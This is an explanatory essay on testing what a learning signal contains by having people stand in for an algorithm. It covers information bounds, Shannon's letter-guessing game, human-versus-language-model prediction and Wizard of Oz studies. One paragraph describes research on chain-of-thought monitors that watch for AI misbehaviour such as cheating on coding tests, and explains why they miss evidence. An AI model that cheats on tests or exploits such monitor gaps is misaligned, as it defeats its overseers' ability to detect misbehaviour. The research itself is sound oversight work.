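# Using people in place of an algorithm to test what a learning signal contains

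## What it means to test a signal by having people read it

Machine-learning systems learn what to do or predict from data such as star ratings, corrections, photograph labels and users' facial expressions. Such data make up a *learning signal*, and the hidden quantity they should reveal is the *target*. Before building a system, researchers can check whether people can work out the target from only the data the algorithm would get. This is a *stand-in test*, and whoever tries to work out the target is the *reader*. Readers are usually people, but a language model can also serve.

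Having people read a signal is useful because a failed model is hard to interpret. Suppose a company wants a music player that films its listener and learns from the face how much the listener liked each song, on a scale from one (hated it) to four (loved it). The engineers collect clips and train a neural network, but it guesses no better than chance. People may listen to music with blank faces, in which case no network would have done better. Or their faces may show plenty about what they like, and the engineers chose a bad architecture or had too few clips. The engineers need a different sensor in the first case and better training in the second, but they can't tell from the network's failure which case they are in.

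In principle, the Bayes error would settle the matter. It is the lowest error rate any model can reach when sorting inputs into classes, and it is determined by the data. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that a team already close to this limit has no reason to keep trying to lower its error rate. But nobody knows the Bayes error of a new signal in advance, so someone has to estimate it, and having a person look at the signal is an easy way to start.

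To test the music player's signal, the experimenter would have each listener privately type in a rating after the song. Readers would then watch silent clips of the listeners' faces, without seeing the song's title or the rating, and guess the rating. The experimenter would count how often they guess correctly.

People can also stand in for the machine live. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person, called the *wizard*, watches the camera feed from the next room and picks the next song, while the listener believes that software is choosing. This tests much more at once, including how listeners behave towards a machine that responds to them, so it is harder to tell what the signal contains. The wizard's choices change what the listener does next, which can't happen with a recorded clip, so a good session may owe as much to skilful song choices as to expressive faces. A live session is a stand-in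 test only if the wizard gets no more information than the machine would. A wizard who can hear the listener humming, for example, has more to go on than a camera would give the software. The arithmetic that follows is for readers of recorded signals, where it is simplest.

### How much a score proves

Before seeing a clip, a reader is uncertain about the rating. *Entropy* measures that uncertainty in bits, which are roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it would take to remove it. If the four ratings are equally common, two questions do it ("three or more?", then one to split the remaining pair), so the entropy is 2 bits. In symbols, with Y for the target and p(y) for how common each rating is:

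H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Once the reader has seen the clip X, some uncertainty remains, on average H(Y|X). *Mutual information* is the drop:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is zero if faces have nothing to do with ratings, and 2 bits if every clip settles the rating completely.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for video of human faces. What the experimenter has is a list of guesses and a list of right answers. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, turns those into a floor on the information:

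I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(k−1)

Here e is the readers' error rate, k is the number of possible answers, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event that happens with probability e. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the intuition. Someone who has heard the reader's guess and wants the true rating can first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer provides h(e) bits. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, at most k−1 answers are left, and identifying the right one takes at most log₂(k−1) bits. So the uncertainty left after the guess is at most h(e) + e log₂(k−1) bits, and the guess must have removed the rest.

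That argument concerns the information in the guess. Getting from the guess to the clip requires a second result, the *data-processing inequality*: nothing computed from the signal alone can hold more information about the target than the signal does. This applies to a reader's guess, a list of facial movements, and a network's inner activations. If the reader can also hear the song or knows the listener, the guess draws on two sources, and the floor applies to their combined information.

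Put in some numbers. With four equally common ratings, readers who are right 70 percent of the time have an error rate of 0.3, and the floor is 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits. At 50 percent right it drops to 0.21 bits, and at 25 percent, which is pure guessing, to zero. (The e in the formula is the long-run error rate. A few dozen clips give only a rough estimate of it, so a careful experimenter would use the pessimistic end of the range.)

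Suppose instead that listeners like most of what they hear, so 70 percent of songs get a four and the other ratings get 10 percent each. A reader who never looks at the screen and always answers "four" is right 70 percent of the time. The entropy of the ratings is now 1.36 bits, and the floor is 1.36 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0. A score of 70 percent was decent evidence in the previous case, but it is no evidence here. This is why every reading score needs a *no-signal baseline*, meaning how well readers do from base rates and background knowledge when the experimenter withholds the signal.

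Counting right answers also throws information away. Suppose a reader can always correctly narrow the rating down to two values but then has to guess between them. The reader is right half the time, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.21 bits for the information in the clip. If the reader could instead have answered "fifty-fifty between one and two", the lower bound would have been a full bit. The information is at least H(Y) minus the reader's average surprise, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this bound on small models that read grammar from a language model's internal activations. They argued for using the best-performing model, however complex, although many of their colleagues preferred simple ones. Their reason was that every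 reader's score is a lower bound on the information, so the highest score is closest to the true value.

Likewise, one person who reads the signal well is enough to show that it contains information, even if others read it poorly, provided that the experimenter allows for having tried several people. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reasoned this way in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, when only one of the six authors clearly beat chance at inferring rewards from recorded faces.

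### Why failure proves so little

If readers beat the baseline by more than chance would explain, and there is no leak, the signal contains the information, because the readers have extracted it. If they score at the baseline, the lower bound on the information falls to zero, which is consistent with both an empty signal and one that carries the full 2 bits. Fano's inequality gives no upper bound, so failure shows only that these readers, with this much time and practice, did not extract the information.

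People in machine learning often treat human performance as a ceiling, which isn't safe in general. *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019) describes the practice of using a human expert's lowest error rate to approximate the Bayes error, the lowest error any model could reach. That may be reasonable for recognising cats, but Ushio and colleagues show a case where it fails. They used a standard set of small photographs, regrouped into two classes, for which around fifty people had labelled each picture. An existing method estimates the Bayes error from how much those people disagreed. The estimate was higher than the 0.05 percent error a neural network had already achieved, so whatever limited the labellers didn't limit what a model could get from the pixels. The labellers had seen the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the official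 labels were in effect based on the full-size ones.

For some artificial images, researchers can measure how much people miss. Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues (*Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, 2023) generated pictures of lung lesions with noise of known statistics, so they could calculate the performance of an ideal observer, one that uses all the information in the image. Six people without medical training picked the malignant lesion out of a pair, 2,000 times for each of 24 conditions. Their efficiency compared with the ideal observer averaged between 10 and 40 percent. These readers left most of the information unused despite plenty of practice, though professionals might well do better.

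Mutual information cannot express the difference between a signal that is empty and one that is merely illegible. Suppose the music company scrambles all its clips with one fixed secret key. Unscrambling is possible in principle, so the mutual information between clip and rating is exactly what it was, yet readers now see static and score at the baseline. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does register the change. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a given kind of reader is able to use. Each rule f takes a signal x and returns a probability for every possible answer. Then define

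H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f\[x\](y) that any rule f in V achieves

and let H_V(Y|∅) be the same quantity when the rules get no signal. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The first term is again the no-signal baseline, now for a particular kind of reader. Usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible rule. If V contains only the rules people can apply by eye, the scrambled clips hold almost no usable information about the rating, and unscrambling them creates some. Usable information can therefore violate the data-processing inequality, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Unscrambling adds no new information about the rating, but it lets people use what was already there.

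Whether a signal is hard to read depends on who is reading. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) turn this into a practical measurement for language models. They train one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on blanks, then compare the copies' average log loss on new examples. They found that two datasets for the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, held different amounts of usable information for the same model. A stand-in test is a rough version of this measurement with people in place of V. The readers' success would carry over to the planned model if it could use every rule that people use and also match the base rates. Their failure would carry over if people could use every rule that the model can, but neither assumption is safe.

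The same structure appears in the supervision of AI systems. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model, a monitor, read that text for signs of misbehaviour such as cheating on a coding test. The reasoning then serves as an *oversight signal*, meant to reveal whether an AI system behaves well. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compare such a monitor with one that sees only the prompt. They prove that seeing the reasoning as well can improve the best possible accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the reasoning adds about the behaviour. A gain therefore requires information, but a real monitor may fail to use the information that is there. They trace this shortfall to two sources. The monitor may misjudge what the model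 will do, given its reasoning (the "information gap"), or it may fail to recognise bad behaviour even when it knows what the model did ("elicitation error"). Either can make a monitor miss evidence that is in the text, though they expect the second to matter more for present models.

### What success leaves open

If people can read the signal, the information is there, but they may be relying on knowledge the model will lack. People reading the music clips, for example, already know what a wince is. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge can matter. Forty people finished a simple, unfamiliar game in just under a minute. Another forty took about two minutes to finish the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were. A learning agent with no prior knowledge needed about 4 million actions for either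 version. In a larger game, masking all the visual cues about objects raised the average human time from 1.8 minutes to 20. Someone who watched people play only the original games would have greatly overestimated how much a player without prior knowledge could learn from the screen.

Knowledge of winces is general, and a model could learn it from enough labelled clips, but a reader may also use knowledge that can't be learned that way. Suppose that before every song the listener and the reader secretly draw a random code that sets which rating each of four expressions stands for. The reader scores 100 percent, yet the clips alone contain no information about the ratings, because without the code every expression is equally likely to mean any rating. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) use the same kind of one-time key to argue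 that a signal counts as information only relative to a receiver. Here the information belongs to the clip and the code jointly, so a player with only a camera would never learn the ratings.

A partial remedy is to give readers the same background in both arms of the test. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends usable information to this case by computing H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X), where B is the background. This difference is what the signal adds for readers who already have B. In the music example, some readers would get the song's title and others would get the title and the clip. Comparing title-only readers with clip-only readers would be a mistake, because the clip-only readers might do worse even if the clip holds exactly the part of the answer that the title lacks.

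The other worry is how much data and computation learning takes. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) criticize mutual information for ignoring both in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. A strange version of the music player shows that a signal can contain the answer and still be very hard for a neural network to learn from. Software reduces each clip to 50 yes-or-no marks (brow raised, lips pressed, and so on), and the listener likes the song exactly when an odd number of marks from a certain list of 20 are present. A reader who has the list counts the marks and never errs. Someone without the list can recover it by ordinary linear algebra from 50 suitably varied clips. But neural networks normally learn by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to their weights reduce the error, and *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*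 (2017) shows that for this family of problems the gradient is almost the same whichever list is the true one. A bigger network doesn't help. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to a much wider class of targets, unless someone tunes the distribution of inputs carefully.

Real faces are surely less contrived than that, but usable information would not have revealed the problem, because it measures how well the best rule in V predicts and ignores how hard that rule is to find. Whitney and colleagues propose counting the examples a learner needs before its error falls below a chosen level. More recently, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defined a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. A rough estimate is the area between a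 model's training curve and the curve's final level. This measure isn't tied to any particular target, so a high value for the music clips might reflect haircuts and wallpaper. Both measures also require training a model, which a stand-in test is supposed to postpone.

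## People as predictors of English text in Shannon's guessing game

Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran an early test that used people in place of an algorithm. He had no model to train. He wanted to know how uncertain the next letter of an English text is to someone who has read the preceding text. The preceding text is the signal, and the next letter is the target.

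In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used published tables of letter frequencies to calculate how uncertain the next letter is when the few letters before it are known. He used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, so someone who knows nothing about English faces log₂ 27 = 4.76 bits of uncertainty per letter. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter as well lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. He had no tables for longer sequences of letters. A table of word frequencies gave him an estimate of about 2.14 bits per letter, but it treats each word as independent of the ones before it, and English has structure that runs over whole sentences. Shannon therefore used a person as the predictor, since anyone who speaks a language has learned a great deal about its statistics without counting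 anything.

### Turning guesses into bits

The player sees the text so far and guesses the next letter. After a wrong guess the player tries again, until the letter is right, and the experimenter writes down how many guesses it took. One of Shannon's passages began like this, with the number of guesses under each symbol:

```
T  H  E  R  E  _  I  S  _  N  O  _  R  E  V  E  R  S  E
1  1  1  5  1  1  2  1  1  2  1  1  15 1  17 1  1  1  2
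```

The player got each letter of THE on the first try but needed five guesses for the R that followed, presumably because a space looked more likely after a complete word. The R of REVERSE took 15 guesses, unsurprisingly, since so many words can follow NO, and the V took 17. After that the word was nearly settled. Over the 102-symbol passage, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses.

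Shannon pointed out that the row of numbers contains the same information as the text. If the player had an identical twin who always made the same guesses in the same order, the twin could rebuild the passage letter by letter from the numbers alone. A 1 means that the twin's first guess is correct, and a 5 means that the fifth is. The numbers are much easier to analyse than the text because most of them are 1.

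Write q₁ for the fraction of letters that the player gets on the first guess, q₂ for the fraction on the second, and so on. For a player who always guesses in the best possible order, Shannon proved that the average uncertainty F about the next letter lies between two sums:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The sum on the right, the upper bound, is the entropy of the guess numbers. An example helps explain the lower bound on the left. Suppose a player needs one guess for 80 percent of letters, two for 10 percent and three for the last 10 percent. The upper bound is then 0.92 bits per letter and the lower bound 0.48. Two different languages could produce these guesses. In one, every letter has three possibilities, with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter. In the other, 70 percent of letters are certain and the remaining 30 percent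 have three equally likely possibilities, which gives 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48 bits. The player still gets 80 percent of letters on the first guess, because a third of the first guesses at uncertain letters are right. Since both languages produce the same guess numbers, those numbers only give a range for the entropy.

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The player could use a dictionary and frequency tables, and a further test gave the player 100 letters of context. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) say in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's wife was the only player. They count 1,600 observations, 100 for each of 16 context lengths, although Shannon calculated the results for the two shortest contexts from tables.

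With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The results for shorter contexts were noisy. The upper bound was 2.2 bits with five letters of context, 2.8 with six and 1.8 with seven. Shannon had proved that the true bounds cannot rise as the context grows, so the rise at six letters must be sampling error, and he acknowledged that there was a good deal of it.

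### What a fallible player does to the bounds

Shannon's proof of the lower bound requires an ideal predictor, who always guesses the most probable letter first, then the second most probable, and so on. Real people get the order wrong, so they need more guesses, which raises the upper bound. That bound is still valid because the twin could rebuild the text from the guess numbers, so the text can't contain more information than the numbers do.

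The lower bound is not valid when the player is an imperfect predictor. Suppose a good enough reader could predict some text perfectly, so its true uncertainty is zero, but a mediocre player still produces the 80-10-10 pattern. The formula then gives a "lower bound" of 0.48 bits, which is above the true value. Shannon knew about this problem. He replied that the formula also underestimates uncertainty, because the possible next letters in real English are hardly ever equally likely, and that by "some rough calculations" this more than made up for human error. He didn't print the calculations. Ren and colleagues treat the lower figure only as a limit on where the upper bound can fall, not as a limit on the uncertainty of English.

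In Shannon's guessing game, people's guesses show that at most 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next letter remain once the preceding 100 letters are known. The no-signal baseline, which uses letter frequencies alone, leaves 4.03 bits. The preceding 100 letters therefore supply at least 2.7 bits about the next one. As with Fano's inequality, this is only a lower bound.

The upper bound, however, comes out too low in small samples, because they miss many of the rare letters that take 15 or 20 guesses. Ren and colleagues could measure this effect because they ran the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 letter predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. When they drew subsets of 100 sessions from their data and extrapolated each to unlimited context, the upper bound averaged 1.34 bits, and the middle 90 percent of subsets ranged from 1.12 to 1.47. Subsets of 1,000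 sessions averaged 1.41. Shannon's 1.3 comes from 100 observations, so it could easily be a tenth of a bit too low.

The experimenters' own headline figure is lower still, at 1.22 bits. They calculated it from only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter, reasoning that entropy concerns the best possible prediction. Preferring good readers is sensible, but a session can also score well because the sentence was easy, the player was lucky, or the player found the sentence online, which the experimenters could not prevent. The 1.41 bits from all the sessions is therefore the safer estimate.

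### Betting instead of guessing

Cover and King replaced the guesses with bets in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). Before each letter, the player divides all their imaginary money among the 27 symbols. The money on the right symbol pays out 27 times over, and the player loses the rest. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities, putting 60 percent of the money on a letter that has a 60 percent chance. If b is the share bet on the letter that turned up, the average of −log₂ b is an upper bound on the uncertainty per letter. This average is the average surprise from the previous section, with the imaginary money as an incentive to report honest probabilities.

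Unlike guess numbers, bets record how confident the player is at each letter. Shannon's game would produce the same distribution of guess numbers for the language where 70 percent of letters are certain and the language where every letter is an 80-10-10 choice. With betting, the scores differ. In the first language, a player who can recognise the certain letters bets everything on them, splits the money evenly three ways on the others, and scores 0.48 bits per letter. In the second, the best possible score is 0.92 bits per letter.

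Twelve people bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. They were given the whole book up to that point to read, and each spent about five hours on the task. Individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. At 1.29 bits, the pot grows about elevenfold per letter, so one dollar becomes roughly 10⁷⁸ dollars by the end. Pooling the twelve players' bets gave 1.25 bits, better than any individual result. Two other people bet on 220 letters from a popular psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30 bits. These figures agree well with Shannon's, but they come from two short passages, and another author or subject might have given quite different figures.

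The method is also demanding for players. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most people gave up before finishing, so the team went back to the guessing game.

### People against language models

For decades people were much better than machines at predicting English text. In the 1990s Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, opened a note by asking what made humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. A model built in 1992 from counts of three-word sequences needed 1.75 bits per character, though on text with a larger character set than Shannon's. By the late 2010s a neural network that had also been given the book up to Cover and King's 75 letters scored 1.31 bits per character on them, about the same as their best player. In 2019, as Ren and colleagues note, a larger network reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27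 symbols. That is lower than any of the human estimates, but the text was different, and the network could use several hundred preceding characters, while the human guesses Ren and colleagues used were made with at most 70.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) makes a fairer comparison by having people and models predict the same text. They predict it in tokens, the chunks of text that language models work with. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one, and these models choose among about 50,000 of them. Sixty people played an online game in which they read a passage from the web, named the most likely next token, saw the right answer and went on to the next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same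 data. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player.

(The 29 percent doesn't conflict with the 80 percent that Shannon's player scored on letters. A token bundles several letters together and usually begins where a word begins, which is also where Shannon found that most wrong guesses occur.)

Language models are trained to give a probability for every token, not just to name the most likely one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second experiment used pairs of tokens instead. Fifty-four people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one generated by a small model, GPT-2 small. They then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that the first candidate was the real one. The experimenters used 1,640 such answers to estimate the players' *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits,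 and found it was worse than GPT-2 small's. This result is less reliable than the first because it covers only 120 contexts, some players found the scoring rule confusing, and anyone who is bad at putting numbers on their confidence gets a poor score even if they know the language well. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure human perplexity precisely.

People don't normally practise guessing tokens, while a language model does little else during training, so the comparison may be unfair to people. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each and still scored between 26 and 32 percent, so people don't seem to improve quickly. But the paper gives their practice time as about five hours in one place and one to two hours in another, and either is short for learning an unfamiliar skill. The players also had to get used to tokens that begin and end in odd places. When the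 comparison included only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, although that filter also removes many of the rare names that models predict well. Shlegeris and colleagues say that with enough practice some people might beat medium-sized models, but they think it very unlikely for much larger ones.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises another objection, that the models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge. This matters a great deal for any claim that the models are better at planning or reasoning, but less for the question of what a text reveals about its own next word. The first half of an obscure footballer's name is enough to predict the second half if the predictor has seen the name before, and a model trained on much of the web has seen far more such names than a person has. So part of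 the structure that people missed is factual knowledge, in larger amounts than one person can remember. Another part is probably the relative frequency of acceptable continuations, which a predictor has to know but a writer doesn't, since a writer only has to find one good way to carry on.

Scores per token also need converting to bits per character before they can be compared with Shannon's. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, had a perplexity of about 12.5 per token on text it hadn't trained on, which is 3.6 bits per token. At three and a half to four characters per token, that is roughly one bit per character, for text that still has its capitals and punctuation.

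In Shannon's experiment, a table of word frequencies left about 2.14 bits of uncertainty per letter. One person with a longer stretch of text reduced that to about 1.3 bits, or perhaps 1.4 allowing for the small sample. An engineer in 1951 could have learned from this that more than a third of the remaining apparent randomness was predictable from context, decades before anyone could build a machine to predict it. But the engineer would have been wrong to take 1.3 bits as the best any predictor could do. The limit is still unknown, and Ren and colleagues couldn't rule out that the uncertainty keeps falling towards zero as the context gets longer.

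## Wizard of Oz studies, and a researcher who played a learning agent

In Shannon's game, the text stayed the same whatever the player guessed. People who dictate to a machine or teach it a task react to what it does, so researchers can't record what people would say to a machine that doesn't exist yet. A Wizard of Oz study makes this possible by having a person, the wizard, respond in the machine's place. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, trace the practice to a 1971 trial of a self-service airline ticket machine, in which a human operator dealt with the booking system on the machine's behalf.

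Two projects from the early 1980s made the method well known. For *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (1983), Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz of IBM simulated a machine that turns speech into text. People dictated letters into a microphone, a typist in the next room typed what they said, and any word outside a fixed vocabulary appeared on the screen as a row of Xs. The vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited, and people spoke either continuously or with a pause between words. The results suggested that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users, and that a large vocabulary might make the machine useful even if people had to pause between words. The study showed roughly how good a speech recogniser would have to be before people would want one, but not whether a machine could do the job, because a typist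 did the recognition.

J. F. Kelley, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, named the method around 1980. Kelley was developing a calendar program that people could instruct in typed English, and at first simulated all of its language processing. In a second run, fifteen people used a real program while Kelley stepped in whenever it couldn't process what they typed, and improved it between sessions. Each new person used fewer new words. Six more people then tested the resulting program. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) recalls that recognition passed 90 percent after only 16 trials, with a program that did little more than match keywords and phrases. Kelley attributes this to the narrow subject, which kept people's language simple.

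The listening typewriter study examined how people behave with a machine of a given quality, which is the usual aim of Wizard of Oz studies. For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2014) interviewed 20 researchers and designers who had used the method. Thirteen had used it to explore design ideas before building anything, eight to collect data and two to evaluate technology. A wizard used to explore a design mainly has to be convincing. In a 1975 study that Pettersson and Wik describe, people typed management questions to a "perfect" English-language system, and the experimenter answered from a database and his own knowledge. Few realised that a person was writing the answers. The study showed what managers might ask such a system, but not whether a machine could work out what they meant.

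Kelley's shrinking list of new words is closer to what a stand-in test is for, which is finding out whether users supply enough for a machine to learn from. There, the wizard's own success is the result, so the wizard may use only what the machine would have. (The wizard need not even be live: in one study of when office workers can be interrupted, people coded recordings in place of sensors.)

### Turvy

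Around 1990, David Maulsby, Saul Greenberg and Richard Mander restricted a wizard in this way. They were designing Turvy, a software agent that would learn repetitive editing tasks by watching a user and listening to hints. They had no speech recogniser or complete learning program, and an earlier system, Metamouse, was too big and buggy to extend. So they wrote down what an agent they could soon build would know and how it would draw conclusions, and a researcher played the agent.

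Maulsby, in *The Turvy Experience* (1993), sets out the rules. Turvy knew about punctuation, word and paragraph boundaries, and formatting such as italics. All the tasks involved editing a bibliography, but Turvy knew nothing about bibliographies or people's names. Suppose the user wants to copy each first author's surname and starts by selecting "Agre", which has two other words before it and a colon and italic text after it. The wizard then had to reason like this:

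1. Describe the selection in the simplest way, here as "a word". If a search for that description would have found the same text, stop.
2. If not, look outwards at the punctuation and formatting on either side. "A word before a colon and italics" picks out "Agre", so stop there. After three stretches of text without success, ask the user for a distinguishing feature.
3. If the description later misses something the user wants, drop a feature. If it finds something the user doesn't want, add one. If neither change fits all the examples so far, start a separate description for the new case.
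4. Check each change with the user, and keep any feature that the user has suggested or confirmed.

The wizard could use only keywords from the user's speech. If the user asked for surnames that come before a colon, the wizard could respond to "before" and "colon" but not to "surnames".

Nobody could work all this out in real time, so the researchers went through every task by hand in advance, gave all users the same entries in the same order, and scripted the wizard's responses. The wizard improvised only when a user gave an unexpected hint, taught in an unusual way or made a mistake.

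The easiest of the six tasks was to change underlined journal titles to italics. The harder ones included putting quotation marks around the titles of papers, making a heading from the first author's surname and the year, and moving authors' initials after their surnames. The researchers deliberately included tricky cases in the data, such as a title with a colon in it, a name in reverse order ("Michalski R. S.") and a two-word surname ("van Lehn"). After a pilot with four people, eight people took part in the main experiment: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. They worked in Microsoft Word while the wizard, out of sight, controlled the same document with a second mouse and keyboard. The participants knew that a person was playing Turvy.

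One user, Kate, copied a surname into a new heading and then typed "88", the last two digits of the date. The wizard found no 88 in her recent actions, treated it as a constant, and proposed typing 88 in the next heading too. Kate objected and selected the digits at the end of the entry, which gave the wizard the right rule. They had more difficulty with a two-word surname. When Kate selected "van Lehn", the wizard asked what was different about this case. She was confused at first, then correctly explained that the two words made up the last name, but an agent with no concept of a surname couldn't use that explanation. The wizard asked whether to look for exactly the word "van", and she hesitantly agreed.

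The main finding for a designer is that users identified the critical features only when the wizard prompted them. They almost never volunteered that something was important or that one case resembled another. The researchers had hoped that users would point at text that mattered, such as the colon after a surname, but hardly anyone did, apart from two people in one task. In the pilot, when the wizard pointed at the colon and asked whether it was important, users thought Turvy was about to copy the wrong thing. Asking people to describe features worked better. Proposing a guess worked best, because users then almost always named the correct feature, even when the wizard hadn't mentioned it.

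Users also picked up Turvy's vocabulary. After hearing the wizard describe a search as "word before colon", they began to talk that way and referred less to authors and titles. In interviews, they said they would have struggled to come up with such descriptions on their own.

Whether users supplied enough information depended on the task and on what the wizard asked. A demonstration was enough for changing underlining to italics. In the harder tasks, a demonstration fit several patterns, and users gave the information needed to choose between them only when the wizard asked in the right way. A team that recorded people silently editing bibliographies might have concluded that they didn't have that information.

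As a stand-in test, though, the study has weaknesses. The results are mostly qualitative, and Maulsby calls the quantitative ones "rather suspect" because there were few users and they varied a lot. Kate's agreement about "van" shows that a user's yes to a guess can be poor evidence, since a lowercase word would have been a better rule. The wizard was being deliberately slow to draw out more explanation. More seriously, the researchers had prepared the data and worked out the right patterns, so the wizard knew what each user was trying to teach. In the music-player test, that would be like showing readers the ratings. The scripted responses followed from the rules, which reduces this problem, but knowing the answer may have influenced the wizard's improvised questions. According to Pettersson and Wik, Maulsby and colleagues suggested that where an algorithm is too complex to follow live,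 researchers could use it to code the results afterwards. Someone who had never seen the tasks could do this coding.

The team later built Moctec, a prototype of only the part of Turvy that specifies search patterns, and replaced the talking apprentice with a more mechanical interface. *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent Through Wizard of Oz* (1992), the team's earlier report, lists as one lesson that studying how people talk to a simulated agent leads directly to a system that can be built. Moctec supports this lesson for one component. Maulsby left open whether a complete Turvy was possible and expected speech to be the hardest part.

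### When a simulation is worth running

Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed the method and proposed a general way to use it. *Design by simulation*, a section of a 1997 handbook that cites their review, gives three conditions for a useful simulation. First, a person must be able to do the machine's job in a realistic time, which rules out, for example, heavy database work. Second, the researchers must be able to specify the future system's behavior in detail, often in more detail than they would need to build it. Third, the wizard must be able to keep up the illusion of being a computer.

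Turvy met the first condition only because of the scripts, and it met the second fairly well. The researchers gave up the third by telling users about the wizard. Users still spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the researcher sitting with them, and they talked about Turvy and the wizard as separate beings. But most said afterwards that they would have spoken less if Turvy had been in another room, linked by phone. They had trusted it to understand speech because they knew it was human. The researchers may therefore have got more hints than a real program would.

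The second condition is awkward because researchers often run a simulation to find out what the system should do. *Design by simulation* recommends working in phases. In the first, the wizard uses full human understanding, and the results help the researchers write a specification that restricts the wizard in the next phase. Two or three phases are usually enough. Pettersson and Wik describe a similar method for tutoring software, in which a teacher starts face to face with the student, then loses channels such as speech and gesture one at a time, along with the freedom to improvise. For someone studying a learning signal, the early phases are preparation, and the evidence comes from the phase in which the wizard receives what the machine would receive. A drop in performance along the way can still show which lost channel mattered.

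### Biases of the wizard, and remedies

Even with a good specification, a wizard may understand too much. Maulsby calls this the key risk of the method, because wizards can apply more intelligence than they realise and so get results that are too optimistic. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. Researchers restricted what the wizard could produce, such as speech or movements, in 90.7 percent of them, but restricted what the wizard could recognise in only 11 percent. That may be acceptable in a study of how people react to a robot, but restricting recognition matters more when the aim is to see what a robot could learn from people.

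The most dependable remedy is to cut off the extra information. In an early project with Ozlab, a Wizard of Oz tool from Karlstad University, a teacher playing a training program began to chat with the user in too human a way. In later sessions, the wizard could not see or hear the test room and saw only what the user did with the mouse. The wizard could still interpret mouse movements as only a person would. With speech, the wizard has to hear a sentence and ignore most of it, which *Design by simulation* describes as one of the hardest parts of the job. It proposes limiting how often the wizard may understand something the machine would not, then checking the recordings and discarding dialogues that exceed the limit. The check requires a precise specification, and discarding dialogues can distort the sample if wizards slip more often with some kinds of user than with others.

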